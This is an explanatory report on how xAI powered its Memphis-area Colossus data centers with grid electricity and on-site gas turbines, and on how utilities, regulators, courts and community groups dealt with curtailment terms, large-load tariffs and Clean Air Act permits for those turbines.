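MLGW, TVA and xAI signed an agreement that requires xAI to cut its use of grid electricity when demand is high. MLGW's public summary gives no notice period, maximum number of hours or penalty. Hardiman's *TVA board to vote on powering xAI* cites a person familiar with xAI's thinking, who said before the 2024 vote that the company planned to be "fully interruptible", able to cut its load to zero when the grid was under stress. This unnamed source was describing a plan, and the signed terms may be weaker.

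TVA's sample contract, the *PowerFlex Agreement*, shows how TVA can arrange to interrupt power to large customers, though it does not show xAI's terms. The contract separates a customer's "protected" demand from the part TVA may interrupt. TVA decides "in its sole judgment" when it needs an interruption to reduce demand on its system. The contract also has an emergency category labeled "30-Minute".

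These terms limit what a customer takes from the grid, but the customer can keep computing if it has another source of power. Energy Central reported that Colossus 1 had 150 megawatts of Tesla Megapack batteries. That matches the site's entire grid supply in 2025, although such batteries typically last only a few hours at full output. Turbines can run for as long as they have gas. Curtailment can therefore protect households from blackouts, which is what MLGW wanted from it, while the AI work continues. For an emergency order to stop a training run as well, the contract would also have to limit on-site power.

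In 2024 MLGW was also negotiating a discounted purchase of more than 50 megawatts of battery storage for itself, which it would charge when demand was low and use at peak times. xAI's own battery installation has since grown much larger. A July satellite image showed 720 Megapacks at the Memphis hub, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. Company and utility executives called the installation the largest in the country but disclosed few details.

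### Colossus 2: a gigawatt without a load study

In *XAI's second data center could use enough electricity*, Hardiman (2025) reported in May that MLGW and xAI had discussed up to 1.1 gigawatts for Colossus 2, enough to power 40% of Memphis. MLGW was not formally studying that load because xAI had not submitted a final request, which the utility requires before it begins a system impact study. On July 22, 2025, MLGW (2025) stated that it was supplying about half a megawatt to the site under an ordinary service agreement and was not powering the supercomputer. It referred questions about the power supply to xAI.

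The first turbines reached Southaven ten days later. By July 2026 the plant there had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, roughly eleven times what MLGW was supplying to both Memphis campuses. MLGW, the city utility, has a duty to study large loads, but it never had to approve the largest one in its area because xAI did not ask it for the power.

When xAI did seek grid power for Colossus 2, it went directly to TVA instead of through MLGW. On August 20, 2026, TVA's board approved a load that its news release describes only as "Load Greater than 100 megawatts", without naming the customer (TVA, 2026). Voltgrid News reports that the *Commercial Appeal* identified the customer as MZX Tech, the xAI affiliate that owns the Colossus 2 site. MZX Tech must build the lines and transformers itself, so it controls much of the timing.

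Musk put the new connection at almost a gigawatt, about 3% of the 34,577 megawatts that TVA's customers drew at the peak of a winter storm in January 2024. The Daily Memphian reported that TVA has said the connection should not affect rates or power in Memphis. Outsiders cannot check this without the contract or the study.

### Large-load tariffs and who pays

If a utility builds a power plant for one data center, the plant may last for 30 years or more, but the AI company could leave after five, and other customers would then have to pay the remaining cost. Many utilities now have a large-load tariff to reduce this risk, usually with a long contract, a deposit, an exit fee and a minimum bill that the customer owes even if it uses less electricity than it reserved. In July 2025, for example, Ohio regulators decided that large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at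 least 85% of the electricity they reserve, for up to 12 years. Such terms also discourage developers from reserving power they may not need.

TVA adopted a data center rate at its August 2026 meeting so that households and manufacturers would not subsidize data center growth. Voltgrid News, citing the *Commercial Appeal*, describes it as a 10% increase for data centers above 5 megawatts and reports that MZX Tech will pay it. *Will utility bills rise from data centers?* (Eggers, 2026) reports that TVA did not show its calculations, so the public could not judge whether 10% was enough. By November, TVA was promoting a $1.7 billion data center deal under its new tariff (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*).

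### Federal, Texas and Louisiana rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission, but states and utilities have traditionally set the terms for connecting customers. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider standard federal rules for customers above 20 megawatts that connect directly to the transmission system. Under his proposal, these customers would pay for all the grid upgrades they required, and those that accepted curtailment would have their connection requests studied faster. Wright asked for final action by April 30, 2026. Readers can check FERC's orders in docket RM26-4 for the federal terms that apply to a particular utility. Separately, in December 2025 FERC ordered PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, to write clearer rules for data centers located beside power plants.

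A federal rule on connection terms would have less effect in Memphis, because FERC generally does not set the terms of service for federal or city-owned utilities. But it does enforce reliability standards on them, and MLGW says FERC requires it to study large loads before connecting them.

Texas has gone further with Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025 and covers new customers of 75 megawatts or more on the state's main grid. An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, disclose its backup generators, and disclose whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in Texas, so that planners do not count the same data center twice. In an emergency, the grid operator can make customers that connect after December 31, 2025 reduce their use or switch to backup power. A Texas data center with enough generators could therefore comply and continue computing, much as Colossus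 could.

Meta is building its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Entergy Louisiana, a privately owned utility, asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve three gas plants, totaling about 2,260 megawatts, to serve this single customer. Consumer and environmental groups intervened, which let them submit testimony and question witnesses. They objected that Meta's contract would last 15 years, about half the plants' expected life, and that other customers could have to pay the remaining costs. Entergy replied that Meta's payments would protect those customers. The commission approved the plants four to one in August 2025.

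The intervenors lost, but unlike the Memphis coalition, they had a formal chance to challenge the utility's evidence before the vote. The argument was still about cost and reliability. Such a commission decides whether power plants are needed and who should pay for them, and Meta's plans for its AI models were outside the case.

### Does on-site generation end the utility's leverage?

On-site generation takes away the utility's strongest leverage, control over the start date. MLGW and TVA could make xAI wait for 150 megawatts of grid power, but xAI could start computing without it. At Colossus 2, xAI did not need a load study before it began. AI computing earns so much per megawatt that a developer has good reason to pay for turbines even if grid electricity is much cheaper.

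A developer may still need the utility for fuel. MLGW is the only gas utility in Shelby County, and xAI paid for a larger connection to its gas main to supply Colossus 1. In 2025 xAI asked for more gas at the Colossus 2 site, and MLGW began studying whether it could provide it. The same duty to serve applies to gas, however, and xAI put its main plant for Colossus 2 in another state.

xAI also keeps returning to the grid. It sought 300 megawatts for Colossus 1 and became a direct TVA customer for Colossus 2. It plans another campus in Cochise County, Arizona, where SpaceX says it would pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades, according to Voltgrid News. Grid power usually costs less than running turbines and gives a campus another source when its own machines fail. When a developer comes back for it, the utility can again set a rate, require new lines and insist on curtailment.

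By then the developer has a working campus and can wait for better terms. It may also keep its turbines: Mississippi has upheld a permit for 41 turbines at the Southaven plant, with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. If TVA disconnected a campus with that much generation of its own, it would raise the company's costs and might force it to run fewer chips, but probably could not shut the campus down. On-site generation therefore only postpones the utility's influence over prices and grid upgrades, but largely removes its power to keep the machines off. The air regulator is better placed to do that for a campus that runs on its own turbines.

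## Deciding whether gas turbines need an air permit

A gas turbine burns natural gas to spin a generator, and the hot flame produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form smog. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much of each common pollutant the air may contain, and each state writes a state implementation plan to meet those limits. Once EPA approves a plan, federal courts can enforce it.

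Whether a group of turbines needs a permit, and which kind, depends on the answers to four questions. The table applies these questions to the Southaven plant in early 2026, when it had 27 turbines.

| Question | How to answer it | Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| Are the turbines a stationary source? | Mississippi's plan covers any "building, structure, facility, or installation" that may emit a regulated pollutant | Yes, according to the NAACP. xAI argues that they are mobile |
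| What is their potential to emit? | Emissions at full capacity all year, counting only limits that are legally enforceable | About 1,733 tons of NOx a year, by the NAACP's estimate |
| Does the total reach the major-source threshold? | 250 tons a year of one pollutant for this kind of plant | Yes, almost seven times over |
| Does an exemption apply? | The list of exemptions in the state's plan | State regulators said yes. A federal judge has rejected the "mobile" exemption |

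Which permit the operator needs depends on the threshold. In Mississippi, even a small stationary source needs a construction permit unless it fits one of fifteen exemptions, such as those for recreational heaters and equipment for preparing food in shops. A source at or above 250 tons also needs a Prevention of Significant Deterioration permit, which follows federal standards and requires the best available control technology. For xAI, the first and last questions overlap because a machine that counts as mobile is not a stationary source.

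### How few turbines it takes to reach 250 tons

Engineers calculate a turbine's potential to emit from its hourly emissions at full capacity:

tons per year = pounds per hour × 8,760 hours ÷ 2,000 pounds per ton

A site therefore reaches 250 tons a year if its turbines together emit about 57 pounds of NOx an hour. The calculation assumes that every turbine runs continuously, regardless of actual use. Thermal images from October 31, 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines then at Southaven running, but the calculation counts all 18.

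The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, an average of about 63 tons each. At that rate, three turbines would emit 189 tons and four would emit 252, so the fourth would make the plant a major source. xAI had 18 turbines on site by the end of August 2025.

The models behind this average differ greatly. Fourteen of the 27 were 13-megawatt machines with selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn NOx in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. The other 13 produced 22 or 25 megawatts each and relied instead on water injection, which cools the flame so that less NOx forms.

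By April 2026 xAI had added six more large turbines without catalytic controls. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) raises the estimate from 1,733 tons to 2,508. The six new turbines account for the additional 775 tons, or about 129 each, so two of them alone would exceed the threshold.

If the 13 large turbines in the original fleet emit at the same rate, they account for about 1,680 of the original 1,733 tons. That leaves only about 4 tons for each of the 14 smaller turbines. The NAACP's engineering expert therefore probably gave xAI credit for the catalytic controls, although no permit required xAI to run them. A stricter calculation would ignore voluntary controls and produce a higher total.

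Enforceable limits can greatly reduce a plant's potential to emit. If a permit limited each of the six new turbines to 2,000 hours a year, their combined potential to emit would fall from 775 tons to 177, below the threshold. Regulators call a plant that stays below the threshold because of such limits a synthetic minor source. The permit that xAI later obtained for 15 turbines at Colossus 1 caps them at 87 tons of NOx a year, or 5.8 tons each. At that rate, 44 turbines would be needed to reach 250 tons.

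An operator can't avoid the threshold by applying for a few turbines at a time. Regulators count equipment together if it has the same owner or operator, belongs to the same industrial category and stands on the same or adjoining land. The Southaven turbines have the same owner and address.

The NAACP's estimates of the 27 turbines' potential emissions also exceed the thresholds for two other pollutants. The estimate for carbon monoxide is about 580 tons, more than twice the threshold. The estimate for formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, is 19 tons, and the threshold for any single hazardous pollutant is 10 tons a year. Fifteen average turbines would exceed that threshold. The estimates rose as the plant grew, and Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the alleged totals in November 2026 as more than 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde.

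The threshold used in this calculation varies by industry and location. It is 100 tons for 28 listed industries, including large steam power plants, a group that can include gas plants that use their exhaust heat to make steam. Thresholds can also be lower where the air officially fails a federal standard. DeSoto County, which contains Southaven, officially meets the standards, but the NAACP cites several years of monitoring data in which the county's ozone levels were too high.

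Potential emissions are also easy to confuse with actual ones. The NAACP calls xAI's plant by far the largest industrial source of NOx in the 11-county Memphis area and notes that the next largest emitted 743 tons in the latest reporting year. This compares the xAI turbines' potential emissions with the other plant's actual emissions. To match that plant, the 27 turbines would have had to emit about 43% of their potential. That is plausible for a data center that runs day and night, but the permit calculation does not prove that they emitted that much.

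### The 364-day exemption in Memphis

The turbines that xAI ran without air permits at Colossus 1 had a capacity of about 105 megawatts by August 2024 and 421 megawatts by the end of March 2025, according to the NAACP. Local officials held that portable turbines needed no permit if they stayed in one place for no more than 364 days.

The 364-day limit probably comes from federal rules on nonroad engines, a category meant for the engines in machines such as bulldozers and portable generators. A portable engine leaves that category once it stays, or will stay, at one location for more than 12 consecutive months, and 364 days is just under that threshold.

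Turbines that arrived in the summer of 2024 reached the exemption's 364-day limit in the summer of 2025, about when Shelby County issued its permit for 15 of them. If the exemption was valid, it covered nearly all of the time xAI had run without a permit. Otherwise, xAI had operated a large power plant for about a year without a required permit.

No court ruled on the question before xAI moved on to its next site. At a public meeting, the company's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, said xAI would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1.

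### The Mississippi regulator's letter

On July 25, 2025, Mayo told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) in an email about xAI's plans for Southaven that the company could install and run the turbines without permits. Four days later, MDEQ agreed in a two-paragraph letter, on the condition that the turbines be on trailers and stay no more than twelve months. MDEQ called the turbines "mobile" and "temporary" on the same two grounds.

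The NAACP points out that neither xAI nor MDEQ cited any law for a "temporary" exemption. The letter also set no limit on the number of turbines. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that xAI kept adding turbines without telling the state in advance. In May 2026, when there were 46, MDEQ said that xAI did not have to notify it. When asked whether there was any limit on the number, the agency said it was "evaluating the situation". The number had reached 69 by July.

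Under MDEQ's interpretation, a company could run a power plant of any size without an air permit, as long as every turbine was on a trailer and was removed within a year. The potential-to-emit calculation, which depends on the plant's size, would not be used.

### Whether a turbine on a trailer is a mobile source

Mississippi's plan exempts "mobile sources" but doesn't define them, so xAI could argue that its turbines were exempt. The federal definition of a nonroad engine offers some support for this argument. It includes engines that can be moved from place to place, and it lists a trailer as one sign that an engine is portable. xAI could also point out that the state's permitting agency had agreed with it in writing.

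The NAACP's lawyers answer with a chain of federal definitions:

1. EPA defines a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine.
2. The turbines don't propel themselves or carry anything, so they are not vehicles of either kind. They could only be nonroad engines.
3. An engine is not a nonroad engine if it is subject to EPA's performance standards for new stationary sources, which EPA issues under section 111 of the Clean Air Act.
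4. Those standards cover gas turbines that can burn at least 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour. All 27 turbines exceed that.

Most of the dispute depends on the third step, because it removes large turbines from the nonroad category even if they are portable. The size limit in the fourth step is low. A turbine that burns 10 million British thermal units an hour would generate only about 1 megawatt, assuming it turns a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, while the smallest turbines at Southaven generate 13 megawatts.

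The turbine standards also define a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while it works, even if an operator mounts it on a vehicle "for portability". A turbine on a trailer can therefore count as stationary. This makes the NAACP's reading considerably stronger than xAI's, which relies on the general definition of a nonroad engine and requires ignoring the exclusion for engines that section 111 already covers.

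The lawyers also point out that one of the smaller turbines is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, and that xAI stood the turbines on concrete pads. "Mobile" sounds like an odd word for such machines, but the definitions would lead to the same answer if the turbines were lighter and stood on gravel.

### Whether "temporary" is an exemption at all

Mississippi's list of exemptions does not include temporary sources. Under the state's plan, the Permit Board can give facilities that will be at a site only temporarily a permit that covers several locations. A company that moves a machine from site to site can thus avoid a new application each time, but it still needs a permit.

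xAI has another possible argument, which the NAACP's lawyers tried to answer in advance. A company needs a major-source permit before it begins "actual construction", and federal rules define that as physical work "of a permanent nature". A turbine that will leave on its trailer might not seem permanent. The lawyers reply that by spring 2026 xAI had also laid concrete slabs, put up three buildings, installed 17 transformers, and run gas, water and electric lines to each turbine. The federal definition specifically mentions foundations and underground pipework.

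This argument depends more on the facts of the site than the mobile-source argument does. A company that parked a few turbines on gravel and connected them with hoses would have a better case than xAI has at Southaven, but it would still face Mississippi's separate construction permit requirement, which applies to sources of any size.

### EPA's January 2026 turbine rule

EPA published new performance standards for gas turbines on January 15, 2026. They include a category for temporary turbines, which may stay at one site for up to 24 months. These turbines must meet a NOx limit that operators can generally achieve without catalytic controls.

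The rule does not authorize running turbines for two years without a permit. Performance standards limit how much pollution a type of machine may emit, while the duty to get a permit before construction comes from the state's plan and the federal program for major sources. A turbine can meet its performance standard and still need both permits. A group of temporary turbines can also exceed 250 tons as easily as a group of permanent ones.

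The temporary category weakens the case for an exemption, because a turbine in it is subject to section 111 and so can't be a nonroad engine. EPA wrote in the preamble that historically it "has not regulated combustion turbines, even those that may be portable, as nonroad engines". A few months later, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case. *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the rule appears contrary to the government's position in court.

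Opponents of the plant sometimes overstate what the rule does. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, writes on its case page *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that EPA "ruled such turbines require permits before they can run". A plant of this size probably does need a permit, but not because of the rule alone. The rule treats portable turbines as stationary, and other laws then require a permit for stationary sources.

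The new standards apply to turbines whose construction began after December 13, 2024. Older turbines, which may include some that xAI brought to Southaven, remain under standards from 2006. The NAACP bases its case on those standards, which already defined a turbine on a trailer as stationary, so its argument doesn't depend on the new rule and covers the turbines that xAI installed before January 2026.

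### The 24-month limit applied to Southaven

On July 30, 2026, MDEQ announced an order in which xAI agreed to start retiring the 69 turbines on August 18, 2026, retire most of them by April 2027, and shut down the last by July 14, 2027. Rozier reports that the order lets 13 turbines run past their original 12-month deadline, three of them by up to five months. xAI had asked for more time because supply problems had delayed the permanent turbines meant to replace them.

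The table compares these dates with MDEQ's 12-month condition and EPA's 24-month limit.

| What the clock measures | Time on site | Within 12 months? | Within 24 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first three turbines, on site from August 1, 2025 | About 12½ months, if they stayed until the first retirement date | No | Yes |
| The three turbines with the longest extensions | Up to about 17 months | No | Yes |
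| The last turbines, which started in July 2026 | About 12 months, to July 14, 2027 | Roughly at the limit | Yes |
| The plant as a whole, from first arrival to last retirement | 712 days | No | Yes, by 18 days |

The turbines would meet the 24-month limit whether one counts each machine or the whole plant. But the plant as a whole would exceed it if further delays kept any turbine on site past the end of July 2027. Meeting the 24-month limit would only let turbines covered by the 2026 standards use the temporary category's NOx limit, and the turbines would still lack the required permits.

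MDEQ had made the exemption "contingent" on that deadline, but agreed to a later one when some turbines were going to miss it. The agency declined to tell Mississippi Today, the newsroom that first published Rozier's article, why it agreed to the change.

How regulators count the 12 months matters for any developer that rotates its machines. MDEQ started a new 12 months for each turbine, so xAI could run unpermitted turbines at one address for almost two years, although most of them would stay for a year or less. The NAACP calls this approach "perpetual exemptions on an installment plan". The federal definition of a nonroad engine partly prevents developers from extending the exemption this way. If one engine replaces another and does the same job, their combined time at the site counts toward a single 12-month limit.

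### What the court decided about mobile sources

On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra M. Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes CNBC's report of her ruling that "the combustion turbines are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's state implementation plan. Brown also rejected xAI's arguments that the NAACP had no right to sue and that such suits are unconstitutional.

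xAI had argued that it relied on MDEQ's letter. As Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports, Brown found that the agency had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but that the court was not bound by it. She based her own reading on the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts.

The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether xAI had violated the Clean Air Act, and an appeals court could still disagree with it. But the meaning of "mobile source" is mainly a question of law, so new evidence about xAI's trailers is unlikely to change the judge's answer. If the turbines don't count as mobile sources, xAI would need another exemption, and the state's list does not include one for temporary sources.

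Courts elsewhere don't have to follow Brown, and other states' plans may be worded differently. But the federal definitions are the same everywhere, so a developer in another state would face much the same argument. Relying on an informal letter from a friendly regulator would also be risky. Such a letter let xAI start within days but did not prevent a lawsuit over the months that followed.

### Where a portable exemption could still work

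The reasoning about turbines doesn't apply to piston engines, which work like a truck's engine. Piston engines have their own performance standards, which exclude engines that qualify as nonroad. A piston engine on a trailer that leaves the site within 12 months therefore has a much better claim to the exemption than a turbine does. These engines are usually smaller, so matching the 495 megawatts of the 27 turbines would take about 200 engines of 2.5 megawatts each. State or local rules might still require a permit for them.

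EPA could also try to exempt portable turbines, but it would first have to publish a proposal and take public comments. Changing its definition of a nonroad engine would probably not be enough, because the Clean Air Act itself excludes engines subject to section 111 standards from that category. EPA would probably also have to remove portable turbines from its turbine standards, less than a year after adding a category for temporary ones. Anyone applying the test to a new site should check for amendments to both the nonroad definition (40 CFR 1068.30) and the turbine standards (40 CFR part 60).

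## What an air permit decides and how it can be contested

A developer whose turbines need an air permit applies to the state or local agency that issues permits under EPA's approval. Federal rules on these reviews, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, require the applicant to report the nature and amounts of its emissions. The applicant must also describe the plant's location, design, construction and operation in enough detail for the agency to decide whether the plant would interfere with a national air quality standard. An applicant that meets the requirements can normally expect the permit, however many people object. Opponents therefore have a better chance if they show that a number is wrong or that the agency skipped a required step.

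### What the regulator examines

The application starts with the plant's potential to emit. Unlike a turbine, an emergency generator need not be counted as running all year, and 500 hours is an appropriate default, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. At that default, a diesel generator that emits 20 pounds of NOx an hour counts as 5 tons a year instead of 88, so a campus could install 49 of them and stay below 250 tons.

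For a major source, the applicant next uses a computer model to estimate how much pollution would reach the ground nearby. EPA recommends first modeling the new plant alone, then, if its contribution is too large to dismiss, adding background pollution and nearby sources and comparing the total with the federal standards. EPA gives regulators considerable discretion over which monitors represent the background and which "few" nearby sources to model individually. Those choices can decide a close case, so an objector's expert should check them early.

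A major source must also use the best available control technology. Regulators usually choose it from the top down:

1. They list every control that exists for this kind of plant.
2. They strike out controls that could not work at the site.
3. They rank the rest by how much pollution each removes.
4. They start with the most effective and reject it only if its cost, energy use or side effects are unreasonable.
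5. They turn the choice into an emission limit.

For example, the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection set a NOx limit of 2 parts per million of exhaust for one gas plant, to be met with low-NOx burners and selective catalytic reduction. That plant also makes steam from its exhaust heat, so the limit does not automatically apply to simpler turbines. But objectors elsewhere can cite it as evidence of what catalysts achieve, and the applicant then has to explain why it can't match that limit.

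Finally, the regulator decides how the operator must prove compliance. A continuous monitor in the stack measures NOx as it leaves. Without one, the operator tests occasionally and calculates emissions between tests. The averaging period also matters, because an operator can exceed a three-hour limit in an afternoon but may take weeks to exceed a yearly one.

### How the Memphis turbines avoided a major-source review

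Shelby County treated xAI's 15 turbines at Colossus 1 as a minor source, so xAI did not need a best-available-control-technology review. The permit caps emissions over any 12 months at 87 tons of NOx, 94 of carbon monoxide, 85 of volatile organic compounds, 73 of particulates and nearly 14 of hazardous pollutants, according to *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*. The last figure includes 9.8 tons of formaldehyde, just under the 10-ton threshold. The thin margin suggests that xAI's engineers planned the turbines' emissions to stay below that threshold.

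Under EPA's 1989 guidance on using limits in this way, a yearly total is usually not enough by itself. The permit should also restrict how the plant runs or require a control device, so that an inspector can check compliance before the year is over. For xAI, that device is the catalyst. The Tri-State Defender reported that the turbines should emit NOx at 2 parts per million, compared with a federal limit of 25.

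By the standard conversion for gas turbines, 15 machines of this size would emit about 85 tons a year if they ran nonstop at 2 parts per million. The 87-ton cap therefore barely limits how long they can run at that concentration, although the Greater Memphis Chamber described the turbines as "secondary emergency backup". At 25 parts per million, they would emit more than 1,000 tons a year and reach the cap in about a month.

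Keeping emissions under the cap depends on the catalysts, and the permit gives the county limited means of checking them. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned compilation of documents from the dispute, reports that the permit has no short-term NOx limit and requires no continuous NOx monitoring. xAI instead records a running 12-month total each month, so a catalyst at Colossus 1 could work badly for weeks before the total showed it. The county's draft permit for comparable turbines at TVA's Allen plant, from about the same time, had both a three-hour limit and continuous monitoring.

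### The two permits compared

Mississippi's permit covers almost five times as much capacity as Shelby County's and went through a major-source review. The table takes the Shelby County reporting terms from Particle.news' *xAI Wins Permit to Operate Gas Turbines at Memphis Supercomputer Site* and the expiry date from *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. The Mississippi emissions figures come from xAI's application, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

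| | Shelby County, Tennessee | Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | July 2, 2025, by the county health department; expires January 2, 2027 | March 10, 2026, by the state's environmental Permit Board |
| Data center | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
| Turbines | 15, about 247 megawatts | 41, about 1,200 megawatts |
| Review | Minor source | Major source, under the federal-standard program |
| Controls | Selective catalytic reduction | Best available control technology, as the program requires |
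| Emissions a year | Caps of 87 tons of NOx, 94 of carbon monoxide, 85 of volatile organic compounds and 73 of particulates | Over 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants and over 6 million tons of greenhouse gases |
| Reporting | Reports twice a year, limits on startups and shutdowns, records for five years | Terms set in permit 0680-00119 |
| Appeal filed | July 16, 2025 | April 9, 2026 |
| Result | County board dismissed the appeal 6–1 on December 15, 2025 | Permit Board upheld its decision on November 10, 2026 |

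The four Shelby County caps add up to about 1.4 tons per megawatt. The Mississippi total is about 1.1 tons per megawatt, if it covers the same pollutants. So the Southaven plant is probably no dirtier for its size than the Memphis one, but its neighbors would live beside a much bigger plant.

### Notice, comment and the Southaven hearing

Before issuing a permit, the agency normally publishes a draft, accepts written comments for about 30 days and may hold a hearing. It then answers the comments and decides. An appeal often covers only issues that someone raised during the comment period. Commenting can be demanding. Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026) on xAI's next permit requires anyone who cites a paper to supply a full copy, give the background and explain how it supports the point.

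Mississippi opened public comment on the permit for the 41 turbines on January 16, 2026, according to MDEQ's *enSearch Online*, the agency's permit database. At the hearing in Southaven on February 17, about 30 people spoke over two and a half hours, the Tri-State Defender reported. None of them supported the permit, and nobody from xAI or the city government spoke. A mother of three who lives less than half a mile away said two of her children had developed breathing problems since the temporary turbines started.

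Memphis residents could speak too. Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state representative, warned that the pollution would reach his constituents in Westwood and Whitehaven. But the board that would decide consists of appointees from Mississippi state agencies, so his constituents could not vote for anyone who chose its members.

Many speakers complained about the turbines' constant hum, and one resident later played the board a recording. Noise is not an air pollutant, so an air regulator cannot refuse a permit because of it. To challenge the noise, residents need a noise ordinance or a nuisance lawsuit. Comments on the air permit can address questions the board must decide, such as whether the application understated emissions or the model left out a nearby factory.

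The permit board voted three weeks after the hearing. The NAACP (2026) complained in a letter that MDEQ announced the meeting on March 5, released its answers to the comments on Saturday, March 7, and put the permit to the board on Tuesday, March 10. March 10 was a primary election day, and the meeting was in Jackson, a three-hour drive from Southaven. MDEQ's director replied that the board always meets on the second Tuesday of the month and had received all the comments. All six members present voted for the permit.

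Rozier (2026) describes emails that show how MDEQ set this timetable. On December 22, an MDEQ official sent EPA the first draft, gave it until January 6 to respond, and wrote that upper management wanted the draft open for comment by January 15. In an email on January 14, EPA staff mentioned a "rush to get this permit finalized". MDEQ denied rushing and said that xAI's construction schedule depended partly on the one-year limit for its temporary turbines. MDEQ had set that limit when it let the turbines run without a permit, and so had added to the time pressure on its own review of the permanent plant.

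### The appeal against the Shelby County permit

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law group, appealed on behalf of the NAACP and the Memphis group Young, Gifted & Green. It argued that the county had wrongly exempted xAI's earlier turbines and therefore issued the wrong type of permit.

The second argument depends on a lower threshold. If a site is already a major source, an expansion needs a major-source review once it adds 40 tons of NOx a year, and xAI's 15 permitted turbines could add 87. According to the appeal, at least 22 turbines were running without permits when the county issued the new permit, which did not cover 11 of them. Those 11 could emit at least 560 tons of NOx a year. If their emissions counted toward the site's total, Colossus 1 was already a major source, and the new permit had to require the best available control technology.

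The Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board, whose members the city and county mayors appoint, heard the case on December 15, 2025. Six people from each side could comment. According to the Memphis Flyer, a local newspaper, the chairman chose the opposing speakers at random, but nobody had signed up to support xAI, so he called on people the company had named. After seven hours, the board voted 6–1 to dismiss the appeal, with L. Yu Lin opposed.

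Accounts of the board's reasons differ. *xAI Colossus Memphis* reports that the board dismissed the case as moot, because nothing remained to decide once xAI had removed the temporary turbines. The Tri-State Defender also reports that the removal helped xAI, and that most board members accepted its lawyer's view that the law was unclear. The Memphis Flyer reports that the board relied on the health department's statement that EPA had told the department temporary turbines needed no permit. SELC's lawyers called the result "a dismissal without consideration of the law on the merits".

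Mootness is a weak answer to SELC's second argument because the type of permit xAI needed depended on what was at the site when the county issued the permit. Removing turbines afterward did not change that. EPA also weakened the federal advice a month later by contradicting it in its new turbine rule.

The vote ended the administrative appeal. By spring 2026, SELC had said it might go to state court but had not publicly filed a case. Meanwhile, xAI had asked to convert its construction permit into an operating permit for 12 turbines (about 198 megawatts) instead of 15. On April 7, 2026, the health department announced that it intended to grant the request and opened a 30-day comment period. The comment period gave opponents another chance to ask for continuous monitoring, this time without having to prove anything about the turbines xAI had removed.

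### The appeal against the Mississippi permit

In Mississippi, SELC appealed on behalf of the same two groups and the Safe and Sound Coalition, which represents Southaven residents. The NAACP (2026) announced the appeal on April 9, 2026 and gave two main grounds for it.

The groups first objected to the air modeling, saying that MDEQ had relied largely on xAI's own analysis and that this analysis played down or ignored pollution from the plant and other nearby sources. Jaricus Whitlock, who heads MDEQ's air division, had told the board that the agency's modelers and EPA's regional office had scrutinized the analysis and that the area would still meet national standards. Since EPA gives regulators discretion over which nearby sources to include, an objector usually has to show that the choice was unreasonable, not just that another expert would have chosen differently.

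The other ground was that the permit required no offsets, which are emission cuts that a new polluter obtains from existing polluters nearby. Offsets are normally required only where an area officially fails a federal standard, which DeSoto County does not. The groups argued that MDEQ's own rules required them because of the area's actual smog levels. In June 2025, SELC had asked EPA to classify Memphis as failing the federal smog standard. If EPA did so, new major sources there would need offsets and stricter controls, so the petition could affect more plants than an appeal of a single permit.

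The appeal went back to the board that had granted the permit, which heard two days of testimony and upheld the permit on November 10, 2026 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* described the outcome as the agency ruling in favor of itself. The federal court ruling eleven days earlier concerned only the temporary turbines, so it did not decide whether the permanent ones could have a permit.

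Opponents who expect to lose before such a board still have a reason to appear. Their experts can testify, and their lawyers can question the agency's modelers. In Mississippi, appeals go to a chancery court, which reviews the record of the board's hearing rather than hearing the case anew, so evidence left out of the hearing is hard to add later.

### Strong controls or approval after the fact

xAI said that its Memphis equipment would make the site the "lowest emitting of its kind in the country", WREG reported. The numbers support the claim that emissions should fall. At their peak, Colossus 1's 35 unpermitted turbines could emit between 1,000 and 2,100 tons of NOx a year, by SELC's estimate. The permit's cap of 87 tons is at least 91% lower. Per megawatt, the permitted turbines are between 7 and 14 times cleaner.

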